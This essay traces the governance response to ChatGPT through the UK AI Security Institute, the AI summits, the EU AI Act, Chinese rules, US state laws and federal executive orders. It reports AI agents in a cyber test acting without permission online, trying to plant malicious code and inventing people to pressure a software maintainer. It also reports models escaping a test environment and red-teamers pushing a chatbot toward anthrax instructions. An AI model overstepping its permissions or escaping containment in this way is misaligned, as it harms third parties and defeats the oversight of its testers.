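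Britain had Google DeepMind in London, a prime minister keen on technology, and advisers with contacts in the industry. Most likely, ChatGPT prompted the government to found the taskforce, and the company heads, Hogarth and a few officials turned it towards safety. GPT-4 and the open letters made their warnings easier to believe. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, traces the institute to the May meeting in Downing Street. In the report, Sunak recalls that the pace of development "was surprising even to" the company heads. That meeting can explain why the taskforce changed direction, but not why it was founded.

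The British government first responded to ChatGPT by setting up an institution to accelerate AI, and it took a small number of well-placed people to change it. This suggests that such shocks don't produce safety institutions by themselves.

### What the institute does

The institute's staff test leading models before and after release, mainly by trying to make them do dangerous things. When New York Times reporters visited in May 2026, four experts were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused until they used a program to send it thousands of prompts. The staff report such weaknesses to the model's developer, which tries to fix them. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

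The AI Security Institute has grown quickly. According to its *Fourth progress report*, it had more than 30 researchers by May 2024 and was opening an office in San Francisco. It now says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It gives research grants and has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

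The British institute cannot block a release, fine a company or demand a model. Companies give it access voluntarily, as eight agreed to do at Bletchley. The institute says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The Star reports that its researchers are not told how companies train their best models. Both could be true if the companies discuss their safety methods but keep the rest of the training secret.

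Companies have good reasons to cooperate with the institutes. *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), which draws on ten months at the American institute, explains that outside tests let companies say someone else has checked their models. The tests may also help protect them from legal liability after an accident. Reich worried that people would mistake the institute for a safety certification agency when it tested only for a few specific dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to differences between countries' tests, according to Raconteur, although both still submit their models.

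On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on crime and national security and would not cover bias or freedom of speech. Reich thought the change was mostly branding, and the institute's current research supports that view. It still studies whether AI systems behave as intended, whether they could evade human control, and how to control those that do not behave as intended.

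In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

The institute has also made mistakes. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, describes an exercise on 28 July in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity problem. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted without permission on the live internet. They tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute admitted its setup had partly enabled this and said it would consider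 monitoring future tests in real time.

The AI Security Institute's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated network that took five months to build. It follows many good security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the institute reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

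The dates also show how little formal power the institute has. Its staff finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November. OpenAI then launched the model, with safeguards on and OpenAI's own highest rating for cyber risk, about two weeks before the institute published its results.

### Four summits

| Summit | Main results | Who declined to sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries, a scientific panel, and early access to companies' models | No major AI power |
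| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety promises from 16 companies and a plan to link the institutes | China, for the ministers' statement |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI by about 60 countries, and large investments | The United States and Britain |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits, endorsed by more than 80 countries | No major AI power |

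The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but the governments that signed it set no concrete policy goals. Both the United States and China signed, which was an achievement because they were already in dispute over exports of advanced chips. Critics complained that the organisers had invited too few people from outside governments and companies. The scientific panel, chaired by Bengio, was modelled on the UN's climate panel and published its first report before the Seoul summit.

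At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, made the most specific promises of the series. They agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level, but nobody could penalise a company that broke these promises.

The Paris summit was largely about investment. President Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation and said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain refused to sign the summit's statement for different reasons, complaining that it lacked practical detail on global governance and contained too little about national security. Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name three days after the summit ended.

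Indian prime minister Narendra Modi announced the New Delhi summit at a G20 meeting in November 2025 and called for a global compact against the misuse of AI, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. The Trump administration had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control", the Deccan Herald reported. The New Delhi declaration was voluntary and dealt mainly with giving more countries and people access to AI, so it was easier for the United States to endorse than a compact would have been. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

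The change of theme began before Donald Trump returned to office. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion to the agenda in May 2024, and the French had already chosen the title "AI Action Summit" when Trump won the election that November. Each host chose its own agenda, and France and India both wanted to attract investment. Countries with no leading AI companies also had more reason to ask about access than about models that only a few American and Chinese firms could build.

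### The network of institutes

Ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They wanted to compare test methods and eventually agree on common ones, so that results from one country could be used in another.

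Reich, who helped launch the network, describes two possible purposes for it. A network of democracies committed to human rights would exclude China, and its members would trust one another more. A network focused on the science of testing could include any government that wanted to avert the worst risks, since AI-assisted attacks threaten every country. China was not among the ten founders but has since formed a similar institute.

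In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. By then Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The new title describes the narrower job of working out how to measure what AI models can do. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on this work, but it does not oblige anyone to reduce the dangers it measures.

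### Why there is no treaty

ChatGPT has led to declarations, promises and a network of AI safety institutes, but no binding international agreement devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. A historical review of earlier warning shots, including Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, helps to explain why. It finds that such events are more likely to lead to international agreements when a capable international body already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a solution is ready.

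Chernobyl met most of these conditions. Radioactive fallout drifted across Europe from a known source, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which the Soviet Union already belonged, had experts who could draft a treaty. Governments agreed on two conventions within five months. Three Mile Island led to no treaty because the accident harmed no other country and the United States could fix its own rules alone.

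ChatGPT met at most one of the conditions. The cause was clear because everyone knew who had made it, though there was little harm to attribute. People used it worldwide, but it did not injure one country's citizens through another's negligence. No international body had both the expertise to test AI models and the standing to bring rival governments together. The institutes have since supplied some of that expertise.

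Interests aligned for a few days at Bletchley, on a text that required no concessions. No solution was ready either. By the time scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, the UN's environment programme had spent years preparing an agreement, and the chemical company DuPont began to support one once it had substitutes for the gases responsible. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. AI had no such substitute, and Reich calls even the standards for testing it "preposterously immature".

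The five conditions fit ChatGPT well, but the review's cases were chosen partly because they were famous, and the conditions overlap and are not strict requirements. Governments negotiated the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any major disaster, the latter within ten years of Sputnik. The ozone hole also lends some support to the argument from Sputnik, because governments acted on a measurement before most of the expected harm had happened.

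### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of MPs that "humans have to remain in control of this technology". Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four guardrails:

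- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told the committee that the experts might even work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He has offered other countries the institute's help and asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

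The institute helped bring this about. Manthorpe reports in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham in the summer. The day before the hearing, the institute's directors warned him in a letter that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to the MPs and credited Sunak with founding the institute. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. Company leaders were among those warning him, as they had been with Sunak in May 2023.

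Judged by the five conditions, the compact has only slightly better prospects than a treaty would have had in 2023. Governments now have institutes that can test models, but they still lack a proven remedy. The directors' letter described current safety methods as having "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

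Political alignment may be the hardest condition to meet. In September 2026 every G20 member, including China and Russia, backed an American framework for light regulation, as reported in The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the meeting that governments should "regulate practical and actual harm", not theoretical harm, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Huang was directly rejecting action before a disaster. Burnham has until the Manchester summit in November 2027 to change enough minds, and Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suspects the timetable could slip.

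Burnham can cite some actual harm. In the week before the hearing, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, though investigators had not yet established the cause. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If the G20 agrees a compact, those attacks may have contributed as much as ChatGPT or any test result.

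## ChatGPT and binding AI law in Europe, China and the US states

Summit declarations are not binding, but by the end of 2025 the European Union, China, California and New York had all adopted binding laws for AI companies. The EU and China built on drafts and rules that predated ChatGPT. Italy acted before any of them, under existing law.

### Italy uses the law it had

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, an EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. It complained that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages.

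OpenAI blocked Italian users. In April 2023 Italy's data protection authority listed the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for people who did not want OpenAI to train on their data. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

ChatGPT prompted the order, but the authority already had the powers it used. It had used them in February against Replika, a much smaller companion chatbot, so it was already willing to act against this kind of product. Because the order rested on privacy law, it could not address cyberattacks or loss of human control.

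### Europe's drafts before ChatGPT

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as running critical infrastructure. Language models fit this scheme badly because they have no single use. Meyer (2023), in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI*, points out that the proposal did not deal with general-purpose systems and mentioned chatbots only to give them "minimum transparency obligations".

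The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT. Its November 2021 progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, describes a new title on general-purpose AI. The title would place the legal duties on a company that gave such a system a specific purpose and mostly exempt the original developer. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* interprets this as excluding general-purpose systems from the law altogether.

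France took over the Council's presidency in 2022 and changed direction. By May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, governments were discussing duties for the developers of these systems. On 18 November, 12 days before ChatGPT's release, their ambassadors unanimously approved a full text.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) defined general-purpose AI by functions such as translation and question answering. If a system could be put to a high-risk use, its developer would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission would first have 18 months from the law's entry into force to decide how to adapt them. A developer could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in the system's instructions.

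OpenAI was already lobbying on the subject in September 2022, when it sent EU officials a paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act* reports that the company says policymakers had asked for its views. If so, officials in Brussels were thinking about large language models before most of the public had tried one.

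### What changed after the launch

ChatGPT "caught European policymakers off-guard", according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). The chatbot's popularity did surprise them, but the technology was less of a surprise because the Council had spent a year trying to fit it into the law.

The European Parliament had more room to react because it had not yet agreed its position. Its lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had published a draft report in April 2022, and the committees expected to vote in the first quarter of 2023. In March 2023 they proposed requiring developers of general-purpose AI to undergo outside audits. The committees voted on 11 May, and the full Parliament approved the text in June by 499 votes to 28.

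Parliament's version put duties on "foundation models" regardless of how they were later used. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks and register their models. Developers of generative models, "like GPT", would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated, design the model not to produce illegal content and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The law firm Sidley noted that foundation models would not count as high-risk by default, so the Act's heaviest duties would not automatically apply (*European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*, 2023).

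France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that resisted this approach in the autumn. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe general-purpose AI as one of the most controversial subjects in the negotiations. The talks ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

| Text | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
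| Commission, April 2021 | None, though chatbots must tell users they are machines |
| Council, November 2022 | High-risk requirements for systems that might have high-risk uses, after the Commission adapts them |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Risk assessment and registration for all foundation models, with extra disclosure for generative ones |
| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation and copyright duties for nearly all models, with testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the most capable |

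The final two-tier scheme took shape late. Ten days before the deal, the Council's presidency circulated a compromise, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023), which it said contained "only very limited obligations". Every developer would have to evaluate and document its models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU that comes from unusually high capability, would have further duties.

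The presidency's draft proposed to identify these models partly by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers. President Biden's executive order had used the same figure four weeks earlier. The final Act lowered the threshold to 10²⁵, which brought in more models, but it required evaluations only from the developers of systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model above the lower threshold cost tens of millions of euros.

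Outside estimates put GPT-4 above 10²⁵ operations and the model behind the first version of ChatGPT below that level. The Act's strictest rules for models would therefore probably not have applied to the product that alarmed legislators, only to its more powerful successors.

The parts of the Act most plausibly due to ChatGPT are the duties that apply to a model before anyone builds a product with it, the systemic-risk tier, and the central enforcer. The Council's 2022 text had left enforcement to national authorities. In 2023 the presidency argued that the new rules for models needed "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement", and proposed an AI Office inside the Commission. Parliament already wanted an office of that name, but mainly to monitor how the law was working.

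The final Act also dropped a proposed requirement for outside audits of models and the Council's plan to apply the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. On general-purpose systems, the draft from before ChatGPT was therefore tougher than the law, at least for developers that did not use the exemption. OpenAI had argued for dropping the Council's plan, but France and Germany also wanted lighter rules, so it is hard to tell how much the company's lobbying mattered.

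Gstrein and colleagues see the Act as a shift "from reactive to proactive" governance. It requires companies to look for dangers before people are hurt, but legislators wrote its rules for models largely in reaction to ChatGPT, which had surprised them.

### A new enforcer and a delayed law

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers must document these models, give instructions to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models have only the last two duties, unless their models pose a systemic risk. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that the systemic-risk duties apply to only a small number of the most capable models.

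In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for the industry, followed by guidelines on who has to comply with the law (DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)). Companies can sign the code to show that they obey the law, but they do not have to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

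For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's 7% maximum is for prohibited uses of AI. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers, which no AI safety institute has.

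The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The month before, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business site Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog, and that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

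Meanwhile the EU postponed much of the original law. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since late July 2026, moved the start of most high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will start in August 2028. The Commission said companies needed more time because the technical standards were not ready. National governments were also behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be its contact for enforcing the Act, a step due in August 2025.

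The Omnibus also gave companies until December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of generative systems already on sale. This four-month grace period was shorter than the six months in the draft that the Council of the EU (2026) was negotiating in April. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

The rules on AI models that ChatGPT helped to add took effect on schedule, while most of the high-risk rules from the 2021 proposal have not yet taken effect. The model rules were probably easier to put into effect because they apply to a few large companies and have one main enforcer, whereas the high-risk rules affect thousands of businesses and depend on 27 national governments.

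### China's second set of rules

China already had rules for machine-made content when ChatGPT appeared. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, had published draft rules on "deep synthesis" in January 2022 and issued the final version with two other ministries on 25 November, five days before the launch. Deep synthesis covers altered videos and cloned voices, as well as text written by chatbots. The rules required companies to label content that might mislead people and to verify users' identities. Some providers also had to register their algorithms with the government under a system set up earlier that year.

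OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies hurried to build their own versions. On 11 April 2023, the day Alibaba unveiled its model, the regulator published draft measures on generative AI. The final measures came out in July and took effect on 15 August.

Companies and legal scholars had criticised the draft, and the regulator softened it considerably:

- The draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final measures require "effective measures" to improve its quality.
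- The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version still requires them to correct the model but sets no deadline.
- All public services would have needed a security assessment. Now only those able to influence public opinion or mobilise people do, though this can include most popular chatbots.
- The draft set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) where no other law applied. The final measures refer to penalties in existing laws.
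- The final measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

Experts disagree about how strict China's measures are. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) finds "strict obligations" on content, training data and privacy. *The European Union AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, calls China's regulation "light-touch" and says it is intended mainly as a signal to speed up technological progress. Both descriptions are partly true. The measures are strict about political content, which must "uphold core socialist values", but they leave companies largely free to do research and sell to other businesses. They also encourage the development of Chinese chips and AI software.

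ChatGPT probably made China's 2023 measures come sooner. They came only months after the deep synthesis rules, which already covered chatbots, so without a surge of new products the regulator would have had little reason to regulate them again so quickly. But the regulator had been writing rules for one type of algorithm at a time since 2021, and would probably have reached generative AI eventually.

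### California and New York start from nothing

No American state had a bill on the dangers of frontier models when ChatGPT came out. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced an outline of one in September 2023 and the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill.

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to be able to shut them down fully, to hire outside auditors every year and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting when the attorney general could sue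 before any harm occurred. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, while Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models. Smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended an approach based mainly on transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

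New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. At the time, federal officials were trying to override state AI laws.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Those that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Much the same as SB 53 |
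| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California also protects employees who report dangers, and New York is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law firm Pillsbury describes the state laws as imposing duties of governance, transparency and incident reporting. None of those duties lets a state stop the release of a dangerous model.

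The penalties under SB 53 are small for the companies involved. A million-dollar fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. Leading developers had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish much of what the law requires, but California can now fine a large developer for ignoring its own published framework or making false statements about catastrophic risk.

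### Did ChatGPT cause these laws?

Premise 2 is that the shock causes the institutions that follow. ChatGPT's effect on them was different in each place. Europe would have had an AI Act without ChatGPT, including some rules on general-purpose AI. ChatGPT changed the content of those rules but does not seem to have sped up the law. Parliament's committees voted later than planned, and the dispute over models made the final negotiations harder. In China, ChatGPT mainly made regulation come faster. The regulator already had the powers and a recent set of rules to build on, so it could respond within months.

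The American state laws are the best candidates for rules created by the shock, because no draft existed beforehand, but their timing fits least well. Newsom signed SB 53 nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, outside the two years in which Birkland looked for effects. By then legislators had seen GPT-4, the extinction statement and many newer models. ChatGPT probably made a bill like Wiener's politically possible, but the bill's content came from people who had worried about catastrophic risks for years.

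The premise therefore fits Europe and China only in its weaker form, which allows for earlier plans. The weaker form also fits Kingdon's theory, since the places that already had a draft or a regulator adopted binding rules on chatbots or models before the US states that had neither.

Europe's timing was partly luck. ChatGPT arrived after the Council had settled its position but before Parliament had, so Parliament could add rules for models to a bill that was already likely to pass. Meyer wrote in March 2023 that the slowness of the EU's process "could in this case prove beneficial". If the Act had passed a year earlier, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment and persuade the same reluctant governments to accept it, without the rest of the law to bargain with.

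## The US federal response since ChatGPT

Four years after ChatGPT's release, Congress has passed no law on the dangers of frontier models, although California and New York have. The White House has been much more active, obtaining two sets of promises from AI companies, founding a testing institute and issuing several executive orders, one of which revoked another. Its latest actions came after an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, worried an administration that had spent a year removing its predecessor's AI policies.

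### A hearing, some promises and an order

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman advised a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, had opened the hearing with a computer-generated imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. In September he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline of a licensing law. That autumn Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI with company heads, researchers and campaigners.

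None of this led to a licensing law. Members of Congress introduced 181 AI-related bills in 2023, but none that set safety rules for frontier models became law. A House task force studied AI for most of 2024 and produced a report with 66 key findings, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). The clearest federal AI law since ChatGPT is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Because that harm already had many identifiable victims, the law doesn't show that Congress will act before people are hurt.

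In July 2023 President Biden's White House secured promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to have outsiders test their models before release and to share information about risks. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It gave government departments many instructions and used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government and hand over the results of safety tests.

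Two days later, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute. It became part of NIST, the standards agency that Congress had made responsible for civilian computer security in 1988. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute study and test their models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

### Revocation and the fight over state laws

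Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to find and undo measures taken under it that might hold back AI. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" (ExecutiveGov, 2025). But in the same statement he promised that CAISI would evaluate AI systems and keep them secure, so it retained much of its old job.

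In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of 103 recommendations for helping American companies win a race for AI dominance. One of them was for CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by late August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of the recommendations and partly carried out another 54. It had made the most progress where a department could fulfil a recommendation by publishing a document.

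The administration and its allies in Congress also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not comply with 50 sets of rules. The plan failed in the Senate after Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against cloning musicians' voices, withdrew from a compromise. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. Nor did the vote show that senators agreed on federal rules, since it only left states free to enforce their own.

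Trump tried again in December with Executive Order 14365. According to the Wilson Center, the order set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and linked it to federal grants. The following month the Justice Department formed a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so in March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws.

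### Mythos as a second demonstration

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave only about 40 organisations access because of the model's hacking capabilities, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Restricted access had helped to prevent GPT-3 from becoming a shock in 2020, but restricting Mythos helped convey the model's danger, because a company was holding back its best product for fear of what buyers might do with it.

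Officials had heard about Mythos before the public did. The Wilson Center reports, citing people involved in the discussions, that Anthropic's leaders told the White House in March that it was an "unstoppable weapon". Mythos therefore doesn't quite fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was more like Sputnik, which Donald Michael described as shocking Washington more than the rest of the country.

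The White House soon began to reverse course. It had spent its first year "systematically dismantling" Biden's safety measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 5 May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government test their models before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with some or all of their safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Such versions let testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

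NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the agency had renegotiated to suit the new administration. They were therefore less new than Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) suggests when it calls them a "sharp change" in policy. CAISI could sign three companies within a month partly because Biden's institute had already worked out how to make such agreements.

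The timing and content of the 2026 measures support the view that Mythos helped cause them. CAISI signed the agreements about four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity four weeks after that. It is harder to say what would have happened without Mythos. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) also credits reports of models evading their controls and the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI. Experts soon realised that other companies had similar models or would shortly, so the alarm would probably have come anyway, perhaps within months. But without Mythos, it is hard to explain why the White House changed its mind that spring.

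### The order Trump almost didn't sign

Some officials had talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", which suggested a regulator that could keep unsafe models off the market. The White House then prepared a much milder order and invited company heads to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the order by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Trump explained that he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

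He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change Lennett found was that companies would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days rather than 90. The overnight campaign delayed the order by less than two weeks but may have cut testing time by two-thirds.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

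| Clause | What it does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Praises American AI companies and rejects "overly burdensome regulation" | None |
| 2(a)–(c) | Orders better cyber defences for military, intelligence and civilian government systems | 30 days |
| 2(d) | Creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, under the Treasury | 30 days |
| 2(e)–(f) | Looks for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws, and expands the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 30 and 60 days |
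| 3(a) | Creates classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of AI models' hacking ability | 60 days |
| 3(b) | Designs a voluntary scheme for early government access to the most capable models | 60 days |
| 3(c) | Rules out using the section to create a licensing system | None |
| 4 | Makes crimes that involve AI-assisted hacking a priority for prosecutors | None |
| 5 | Gives nobody a right to sue the government over the order | None |

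The clearinghouse resembles CERT, the response team that DARPA set up after the Morris worm, but on a larger scale. AI models can find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several groups may waste time on the same flaw. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search, check that each reported flaw is real, and decide which repairs are most urgent. Members of Congress had asked for such a plan on 13 May, in a letter from Rep. Latta's office (2026). Like CERT, the clearinghouse depends on voluntary cooperation, so it can't make a company repair anything.

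The third section contains the scheme for testing models. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified threshold. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners might be power companies or banks, which could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get a similar one.

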